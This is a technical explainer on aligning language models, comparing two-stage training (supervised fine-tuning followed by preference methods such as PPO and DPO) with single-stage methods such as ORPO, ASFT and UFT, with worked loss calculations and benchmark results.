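# Single-stage alignment, two-stage training, and whether data matters more than the algorithm

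## How language models are aligned in two stages

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text. Pretraining, the first and most expensive step in building such a model, trains the network on trillions of tokens of text to produce a base model. Alignment, in the narrow sense common in this literature, is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions in ways people approve of.

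Since 2022, the standard recipe for alignment has had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Newer single-stage methods, such as ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), combine the two stages in one training run.

### Supervised fine-tuning

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that pretraining optimises a base model to continue text in the manner of its training data, and that following instructions is a different task. After "How do I clean my car?" a base model may well produce four more questions about cars, because the web is full of lists of questions.

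SFT narrows this gap with a collection of prompts, each with an example answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss (the number that training drives down) is the negative log-probability of the answer:

L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The product is 0.1, and the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30 (all logarithms here are natural). Training changes the network's parameters to raise the product, which lowers the loss. The loss weights every token equally, whether it is a filler word or the figure that makes the answer correct.

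The loss has no term for a bad answer. Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" and the example answer is "100 °C". Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "100 °C" must lower the probability of other answers. But the loss is the same whether that probability is taken from "90 °C", which is wrong, or "212 °F", which is right.

An experiment in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this matters in practice. The team built a chat model from Mistral 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. After one round of SFT, it scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. A second round of SFT on only the top-rated answers from a preference dataset lowered the score to 6.19. When the second round was instead preference training on the same dataset, with the worse answers included, the score rose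 from 6.64 to 7.00. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and on a second chat test the gain from preference training was within the margin of error. Still, the result fits the idea that the rejected answers carry information that the good answers alone do not.

### Preference pairs, reward models and PPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

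Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and first ran SFT on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single label is noisy and it makes sense to model a preference as a probability.

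The usual model for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap counts. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

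To estimate the scores, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model. They took an SFT model, removed its last layer and had it output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one.

The last step was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The model under training writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

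r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. Its average over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in its training data, so without some limit like this, optimisation tends to produce poor text that still gets a high score.

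The recipe worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But it is demanding to run, because PPO keeps four models in memory at once (the model under training, the reference, the reward model and a "value" model that predicts rewards) and needs newly generated answers throughout training. For mathematics and code, as Wang and colleagues describe, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, but no such program exists for open-ended requests.

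### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the reward model and the sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same goal as PPO, which is high reward with a KL penalty against a reference model π_ref. That goal has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

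π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the two models' probabilities for the two answers:

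L_DPO = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, which is also where DPO starts training. An answer's implicit score is therefore β times the change in its log-probability since training began. In the original objective, β set the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference. In the DPO loss, it sets how far apart the two answers' log-probability changes must be before the loss flattens out, so a smaller β lets the model move further.

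In this invented example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50, and beta is 0.1. Log-probabilities this low are normal because any whole answer is very improbable. The table shows the starting point and two possible outcomes of training.

| | At the start | Chosen rises, rejected falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −60 | −56 | −61 |
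| Log-probability of rejected answer | −50 | −54 | −59 |
| Change for chosen answer | 0 | +4 | −1 |
| Change for rejected answer | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Margin (beta × difference of the changes) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.371 |

At the start the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The gradient then pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both with weight β · σ(−margin). This weight falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.031 when the margin reaches 0.8, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less and less effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

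In the last column, the chosen answer has become less probable than it was, yet the loss is the same as in the column beside it, because the loss depends only on the gap. The chosen answer's probability can fall because both answers depend on the same model parameters and often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one.

In both outcomes, the rejected answer is still about seven times as probable as the preferred one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) measured how common this is. With beta at 0.1, the implicit scores of their Mistral-based model ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model's actual probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, no better than chance. With beta at 0.01, the actual probabilities ranked 60.5% correctly.

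Beta also affects the quality of the answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test described below, the same model scored 14.0 with beta at 0.1, 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, did best at 0.02 and broke down entirely at 0.005. The developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had both used 0.1. An experiment that runs DPO at the usual 0.1 and a rival method at its best setting may therefore understate how well DPO performs.

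### Why supervised fine-tuning came first

In the InstructGPT and DPO recipes, the second stage depends on the first to produce answers worth comparing. A reward model would learn little about good assistance from preference labels on two rambling continuations from a base model. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparison data from SFT models and some from later PPO models.

SFT also produces the reference model. Both PPO and DPO pull the trained model back towards its reference, which makes sense only if the reference already behaves roughly as it should. If the reference were a base model, this pull would discourage the trained model from switching from continuing text to answering questions. Rafailov and colleagues add that staying close to a good reference keeps answers varied, whereas unconstrained training can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

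DPO also depends on how well the data matches the model. It measures changes in probability on the answers in its dataset. If the reference model would almost never write those answers, DPO is measuring text very unlike what the model produces. Rafailov and colleagues therefore use the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference whenever they have it. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they first run SFT on the chosen answers, which brings the reference closer to the data.

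Much later work departs from this last part of the recipe. Tunstall and colleagues, whose Zephyr set-up many comparisons copy, ran SFT on one dataset and DPO on pairs written entirely by other models. SFT still gave them a reference model and taught the chat format, which the model failed to learn when they applied DPO directly to the base model. Besides the loss, their two stages differed in peak learning rate, which governs the size of each training step and was forty times smaller for DPO than for SFT. A method that merges the stages has to use one rate for both.

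### UltraChat and UltraFeedback

Most of the comparisons between alignment methods use the same two datasets, and the habits of these datasets find their way into the results.

UltraChat supplies the example answers for SFT. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, generated about 1.5 million dialogues by having two copies of ChatGPT exchange messages, with one playing the user. The dialogues cover questions about the world, creative writing, and tasks on existing texts, such as summarising and translating. Tunstall and colleagues first trained on all of them, but the resulting model made capitalisation errors and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They then corrected the capitalisation in the data and filtered out the unhelpful replies.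 This filtered version is the one in general use, and it contains 207,865 dialogues according to Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

The preference pairs come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), which collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets. Four models answered each instruction, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

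To turn the scores into pairs, Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores, took the answer with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random, rather than taking the worst answer, because this gave more varied and more difficult pairs. Later versions differ a little in size; *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 60,908 pairs. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of these labels, argues that reducing the scores to a single label means choosing between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict, a value judgment that the separate scores left open.

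### How the tests work

A request like "write a polite email to my landlord" has no single correct answer, so the two main chat tests use a strong language model to judge the responses.

In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model tested against itself gets 50%.

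Judges of this kind score long answers higher. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against its own standard answers. Its win rate was 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

They correct for length with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how its length differs from the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. With this correction, the detailed answers scored 51.6% and the concise ones 41.9%, so padding has almost no benefit, although concise answers are still penalized somewhat.

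Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Open models that had gone through preference training fell furthest in the corrected ranking. This is a serious problem for comparing alignment methods, because a method that only makes answers longer can look better on the raw score.

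Arena-Hard is shorter and more difficult. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. They had a model rate the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500, many of them technical. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates the tested model's answer against an older GPT-4's on a five-point scale. It does this twice per prompt, with the order of the two answers swapped, because position can also affect the rating. The Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a score.

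Neither test is free of bias. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour models trained on GPT-4's own output. The concern is fairly strong here because ChatGPT wrote the SFT answers, GPT-4 scored the preference data, and a GPT-4 model usually grades the result.

GSM8K avoids the problem because its answers are numbers that a program can check. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, assembled about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eleven steps. GSM8K stopped being a hard test some time ago. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5% for a model with only 1.3 billion parameters, with a second model picking the best of several attempts. GSM8K is still useful for checking whether a change in alignment training has helped or harmed a small model's arithmetic.

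### The two questions

Training in one stage is simpler than training in two, and it needs neither an intermediate model nor a reference model. However, early controlled evidence suggests that it works less well. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% with ORPO as originally designed, in a single stage, and 24.1% when they ran its preference term after a separate SFT stage. The gap may come from merging the stages or from differences in data, compute and tuning, and it takes some work to establish which.

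Ivison and colleagues varied both the preference data and the algorithm. They found that better data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved performance by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. If that pattern holds widely, the choice of which pairs to train on may matter more than the choice between one stage and two. But the size of each effect depends on which datasets and algorithms are compared.

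## What counts as a single-stage method

Researchers call a method "one-stage", "single-step" or "monolithic" when it leaves out part of the two-stage recipe, but they do not all mean the same part. A method can do without any of four things:

1. the separate SFT run that comes before preference training
2. the reference model
3. the separate SFT dataset, such as UltraChat
4. the preference data

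In the strict sense, a single-stage method turns a base model into an aligned model in one training run with one objective. It can still keep a reference model or draw on two datasets. A method that starts from an SFT model is the second of two stages, even if it has no reference model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues use the term more narrowly, reserving "one-stage" for methods that add an SFT loss and a weighted preference loss on the same pairs, with no reference model. Their definition combines the first three items. *ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is looser and describes SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, as "single-step", although SimPO starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

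### Methods without a reference model

ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) is the clearest single-stage method. It trains a base model directly on preference pairs. The loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a penalty, weighted by lambda, that pushes the rejected answer's probability down relative to the chosen one's. The paper's Mistral model was fine-tuned only on UltraFeedback, which eliminated the first three items on the list at once.

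ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) has the same structure, except that its preference term raises or lowers each answer's probability separately. Its loss also needs no earlier SFT stage. But Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so their results come from an additional stage of training. Whether a run is single-stage depends on both the loss and the model it starts from.

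The same complication affects ORPO. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) started ORPO from SFT models when comparing it with other methods, because this worked better than starting from base models. Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed the SFT term from the loss in some runs, leaving only the penalty. "ORPO" in a table of results can therefore mean the full loss on a base model, the full loss on an SFT model, or the penalty alone on an SFT model.

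SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Meng and colleagues used it as the second stage of two-stage training. They first ran SFT on UltraChat, or took a ready-made instruction-tuned model, and then applied SimPO to preference pairs.

Most of the published figures on savings concern the reference model. Hong and colleagues count forward passes, the computations that give the probability of an answer. DPO needs four per pair, because the trained model and the reference model each process both answers. ORPO needs two because it has no reference model. The total saving is less than half because both methods also need a backward pass for each answer, which works out how to change the parameters and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that rule of thumb, ORPO uses about a quarter less computation per pair.

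Measured savings are a little lower. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO took about 20% less time and used 10% less memory than DPO, though they add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately from training, which is not standard practice. Wang and colleagues report that ASFT took 13% less time and used 16.7% less memory. Both teams started from models that had already been fine-tuned, so none of these savings comes from merging the stages.

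### DPO with an added SFT term

Some versions of DPO include an SFT loss on the chosen answer:

L = L_DPO − γ · log π(y_w | x)

Here γ sets the weight of the SFT term. The loss looks as merged as ORPO's, but the SFT term serves a different purpose, which is to stop DPO from going wrong.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only three possible answers, a, b and c, and a dataset of one pair, in which a beats b. DPO reaches its lowest loss as soon as b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. The model can therefore give half its probability to c, a bad answer that never appeared in the data. The SFT term rules this out because its loss keeps falling until a has all the probability. According to *3D-Properties* (2024), once the rejected answer is very improbable, DPO's gradient stops raising the probability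 of the chosen one, while the SFT term's gradient still raises it.

Liu and colleagues' method is a second stage with an extra safeguard, since it starts from a reference model that has already been through SFT. Their experiments follow the Zephyr recipe.

### One run on two kinds of data

A single run can also use both an SFT dataset and a preference dataset. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly make each training step either a DPO step on preference pairs or an SFT step on example answers. On average, this optimises a weighted sum of the two losses, so it fits the strict definition. The DPO steps still need a reference model. They use one loss per step because computing both every time takes much more memory, so merging the stages does not automatically reduce the resources training needs.

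Unified fine-tuning (UFT) goes further and puts both kinds of data into one format. *UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) turns every training example into a prompt, an answer and a score between 0 and 1. The alignment data come with scores, and each SFT example gets the maximum score of 1, on the assumption that its answer is good. The method then compares each given score with DPO's implicit score, r, which is beta times the change in the answer's log-probability from the reference model.

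For an SFT example, the loss is the squared distance between σ(r) and 1:

L = (σ(r) − 1)²

The reference is the base model itself, so r starts at 0 and σ(r) at 0.5. Lowering the loss means raising the answer's probability, as in SFT, but the push weakens as the answer becomes more probable. With beta at 0.01, as in the experiments, σ(r) reaches 0.9 when the answer's log-probability has risen by about 220. For an answer of 300 tokens, this makes the average token about twice as probable as under the base model. By then the push on the log-probability has dropped to 7% of its initial strength, whereas in plain SFT it stays constant. If the same squared loss is used for the scored answers, training on a score of 0.5 leaves the answer's probability unchanged, and training on a lower score reduces it.

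The main experiment combined 20,000 UltraChat examples with 20,000 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored answers. The two-stage runs used the same data in sequence. They started with SFT, followed by DPO, KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) or UNA, the score-matching loss that UFT builds on.

On Mistral 7B, UFT had a length-controlled win rate of 8.3%, SFT alone 8.1%, and the two-stage models only 0.6% to 1.3%. The second stage therefore sharply lowered the win rate, and it made the answers five to seven times as long, close to the length of the base model's. DPO does not normally do this. Meng and colleagues also started from a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraChat, and DPO on UltraFeedback raised its win rate from 8.4% to 15.1%. The two-stage baselines in the UFT experiment probably failed for some reason unrelated to the number of stages.

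The results for Qwen 32B are more informative. On chat quality, UFT scored 13.79%, and SFT followed by UNA scored 13.75%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, UFT scored 64.1 and the two-stage method scored 57.3. For this model, merging the stages did not reduce chat quality and may have helped with following precise instructions.

### Methods that leave out a stage

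Other methods have one stage because they drop the other one.

Preference-oriented supervised fine-tuning (PoFT) sounds like a merged method, but its "preference" is between models. Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use ordinary SFT examples and no preference pairs. For each example answer, they compute the average log-probability per token under the model being trained, r, and the mean of the same quantity over several models that other developers have already aligned, r_other. The Bradley-Terry model then rewards the trained model for exceeding the others:

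L = −log σ( r − r_other )

The gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by a weight, p_other / (p_other + p), where p and p_other are the per-token probabilities that correspond to r and r_other. Suppose the trained model gives an answer's tokens a typical probability of 0.4. If the aligned models give those tokens 0.6, the weight is 0.6. If the aligned models give them 0.1, the weight is 0.2, and the example has a third as much influence. In effect, the method uses the aligned models to filter the data, assuming that they assign low probability to poor answers.

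With Mistral 7B, PoFT raised the average score on six standard tests from 61.9 to 63.5 on one SFT dataset and from 63.3 to 63.7 on UltraChat. The differences on chat tests were mostly small. PoFT is best seen as an improved first stage, since Fan and colleagues class it as a form of SFT and running DPO afterwards improved the results further.

Training can also stop after ordinary SFT. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference data. In a human study, the model's answers were as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

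The opposite choice is to skip SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran DPO and seven other preference losses directly on a base model in an experiment on how much SFT data is needed. With DPO, the base model must then also serve as the reference. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that, for reasoning tasks, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 applied reinforcement learning to a base model without any supervised reasoning examples.

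All of these can meet the strict definition, since each can take a base model through one run with one objective, but they don't combine learning from example answers with learning from judgments of quality. The argument about single-stage training is mainly about merged methods, which do both in the same run. The table shows what each method needs.

| Method | Separate SFT run | Reference model | Separate SFT dataset | Preference pairs | Single-stage |
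|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| SFT, then SimPO | Yes | No | Usually | Yes | No |
| SFT, then DPO with an SFT term | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| ORPO or ASFT on a base model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, merged |
| Alternating DPO and SFT steps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, merged |
| UFT | No | Yes (base model) | Yes | No (scores) | Yes, merged |
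| PoFT alone | No | No (other aligned models) | SFT data only | No | Yes, not merged |
| SFT on a small curated set | No | No | SFT data only | No | Yes, not merged |
| DPO on a base model | No | Yes (base model) | No | Yes | Yes, not merged |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | No | Optional | No | No (checked answers) | Yes, not merged |

### Two senses of "replace"

The claim that single-stage training can replace two-stage training has two senses, and they call for different evidence.

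In the first sense, a single-stage method must do as well as two-stage training when both get the same prompts and answers and a similar amount of compute and tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues designed their test of ORPO this way. They used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training, so that the two-stage model gained no extra knowledge from UltraChat. They also let the single-stage runs go through the data twice, to match one pass of SFT and one of preference training. Under these conditions, single-stage ORPO fell about nine points short, as reported earlier.

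In the second sense, a single-stage method must give acceptable results with less data or compute. It may even score somewhat lower than a two-stage method, as long as the saving is worth it. Hong and colleagues' best-known comparison is evidence of this kind. Their Mistral model, trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, had a win rate of 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr, the two-stage model built from the same base model, had 11.0%. This is a tie, since each figure has a standard error of about one point.

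The tie is weak evidence about the first sense, because the two models differed in their data and tuning as well as in the number of stages. It is fairly good evidence for the second sense, since ORPO reached Zephyr's level without the separate SFT run or its UltraChat data. How much quality a developer should give up for such a saving depends on how the model will be used. A small team that retrains its model weekly might accept a loss of several points, while a company that trains one model for millions of users probably would not.

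## How ORPO and ASFT merge the two losses

ORPO grew out of a small experiment on SFT. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model from Meta with 350 million parameters, on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with a better and a worse reply. They didn't train on the rejected answers, but the log-probability of those answers rose along with that of the chosen ones, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

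Training on the chosen answer can also make the rejected answer more likely, because the two overlap. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training on one example changes a model's predictions for others, describes the effect as a local pull, in which raising one answer's probability also raises the probability of similar answers. Under DPO, the overlap can instead lower the chosen answer's probability.

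Hong and colleagues treat the rise in the rejected answers' probability as a defect and trace it to the missing term for bad answers in the SFT loss. The rise can be useful, though, if a later stage reverses it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* causes it deliberately in one experiment, by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers and then running DPO. Before the DPO stage, the model did slightly worse than one trained on chosen answers alone, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO (four passes through the data), it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. A single-stage method has no later stage, so it has to hold down the probability of the rejected answers while it raises that of the chosen ones.

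### The ORPO loss

ORPO starts from a length-normalised probability. For an answer y of m tokens,

P(y | x) = exp( (1/m) · log π(y | x) )

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The three-token answer from the first section had a total probability of 0.1, so its P is the cube root of 0.1, or about 0.46. Without this normalisation, a long answer would score far below a short one just because it has more tokens.

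The odds of an answer are

odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

so a P of 0.25 gives odds of 1/3, a P of 0.5 gives 1, and a P of 0.9 gives 9. Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to produce the answer than not to produce it. This is only a loose reading, because P is a per-token average. A 300-token answer with a P of 0.3 has a real probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷. If the formula used that number, 1 − P would be practically 1 and the odds would equal the probability. The odds make a difference only because of the length normalisation.

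The preference term compares the odds of the two answers, and the full loss adds it to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w | x) + λ · L_OR

The first term of L_ORPO is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the log-odds as each answer's score.

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a P of 0.30 and the rejected answer a P of 0.25:

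- The odds are 0.429 and 0.333, and their ratio is 1.286.
- The log of the ratio is 0.251, and σ(0.251) is 0.5625.
- The odds-ratio loss is −log 0.5625, or 0.575.
- The SFT loss is −log 0.30, or 1.204.
- With lambda at 0.1, the total is 1.204 + 0.058, or about 1.26.

ORPO is closer to DPO than its name suggests. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, showed that when the two probabilities are close together, the odds-ratio loss is almost the same as

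−log σ( (log P(y_w | x) − log P(y_l | x)) / (1 − P(y_l | x)) )

In the example, this formula gives 0.579 instead of 0.575. It is a DPO loss with no reference model, per-token averages in place of totals, and a beta of 1/(1 − P), which varies from pair to pair and is 1.33 here. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues published shortly after ORPO, has nearly the same form, but its beta is fixed and it also requires a minimum gap between the two answers.

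### The gradient

The gradient of the odds-ratio loss is

∇L_OR = −δ · ( ∇log P(y_w | x) / (1 − P(y_w | x)) − ∇log P(y_l | x) / (1 − P(y_l | x)) )

where δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio). The formula in the ORPO paper lacks the minus sign at the front; taken literally, it would make training favour the rejected answer.

The factor δ works like the weight in DPO's gradient. It is near 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected answer and near 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one.

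The factor 1/(1 − P) grows with P, from 1.1 at a P of 0.1 to 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when P is low, which contradicts the formula, though their next sentence correctly has the model adapting faster as the chosen answer's likelihood increases. For rejected answers this is sensible, because the strongest push falls on the bad answers in which the model is most confident. For chosen answers, δ shrinks as fast as 1/(1 − P) grows, so their product stays bounded.

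The next table shows the combined effect of the two loss terms when lambda is 0.1. The last two columns give the weights on the gradients of the two answers' average log-probabilities. The upward weight includes 1 from the SFT term.

| P(chosen) | P(rejected) | Odds-ratio loss | Upward weight, chosen | Downward weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.116 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
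| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.201 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.504 | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.091 | 1.14 | 0.95 |

In the worked example, the upward push is 18 times as strong as the downward one. At this setting, ORPO is mostly SFT, with a penalty that becomes large only when the model is much more confident in the rejected answer than the chosen one.

### What lambda changes

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of lambda, and the log-probabilities changed largely as expected from the table. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more probable, the rejected answers did not become less probable, and the two stayed close together. At 0.5, the chosen answers rose and the rejected ones fell. At 1.0, both fell and the gap between them widened, so the SFT term did not stop the chosen answers from becoming less probable.

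To show that ORPO fixes the problem in the original experiment, Hong and colleagues repeated it on the same model and data with the full loss. The log-probability of the rejected answers now fell, while that of the chosen answers rose about as much as under SFT. But this run used a lambda of 1.0, well above the values for their best-known models, which were 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. At 0.1, ORPO widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers only slightly and leaves the rejected answers about as probable as before.

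The choice of lambda also affected what the model was good at. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model trained with a lambda of 1.0 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where answers are right or wrong. It did better on role-play, humanities and science questions, which leave more room for style. Hong and colleagues suggest that a large lambda fits the model too closely to the chosen answers in the training set. They don't recommend one value for every purpose. Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best single-stage results at 1.0, the highest value they tried.

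### ASFT and the SFT term inside it

ASFT keeps the SFT loss and the odds but scores the two answers separately:

L_align = −log σ( log odds(y_w) ) − log σ( −log odds(y_l) )

L_ASFT = −log P(y_w | x) + λ · L_align

(Wang and colleagues call the weight beta, but it does the same job as ORPO's lambda.) The expression is simpler than it looks. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability, so σ(log odds(y)) is just P(y | x), and σ(−log odds(y)) is 1 − P(y | x). Therefore

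L_align = −log P(y_w | x) − log(1 − P(y_l | x))

The first part is the SFT loss again. ASFT as a whole is SFT with a weight of 1 + λ, plus a separate penalty on the rejected answer:

L_ASFT = −(1 + λ) · log P(y_w | x) − λ · log(1 − P(y_l | x))

With the same probabilities as before, the alignment term is 1.204 + 0.288, or 1.492, and the total at lambda 0.1 is 1.353.

Gorbatovski and colleagues derived the exact relation between the two preference terms:

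L_OR = L_align + log( P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) )

where P_w and P_l are short for the two answers' normalised probabilities. In the example, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70, which is 0.4. Since log 0.4 is −0.9163, the sum is 1.4917 − 0.9163 = 0.5754, which matches the odds-ratio loss calculated earlier.

Two weighted coins can illustrate how ASFT's and ORPO's terms are related. The coin for the chosen answer lands heads with probability 0.30, and the coin for the rejected answer lands heads with probability 0.25. ASFT's term is the negative log-probability that the first lands heads and the second tails, which is −log 0.225. ORPO's term is the negative log-probability of the same outcome given that exactly one coin lands heads. Exactly one lands heads with probability 0.4, so the term is −log(0.225 / 0.4). Dividing by a probability cannot make a positive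 number smaller, so ORPO's term can never exceed ASFT's.

ORPO's preference term is a pairwise loss, which depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, while ASFT's is a pointwise loss, which pushes each answer's score up or down on its own. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 in one pair, and 0.02 and 0.0025 in another. The odds ratio is 8.14 in both pairs, so ORPO's preference term is 0.116 for both. ASFT's is 1.26 for the first pair and 3.91 for the second, because the chosen answer in the second pair is much less probable.

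Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that both preference terms already contain the SFT loss, which may make the separate SFT term redundant. This is clearly true for ASFT, but the case is weaker for ORPO. The SFT loss appears in the identity, but the added logarithm can cancel most of it, as it does for the second pair. ORPO's preference term alone does not require the chosen answer to be probable, and a base model that has not yet learned the chat format probably needs the SFT term to make that answer probable.

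The extra term may even harm a model that has already been through SFT. When Zhao and colleagues added it to a length-normalised version of DPO, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9%.

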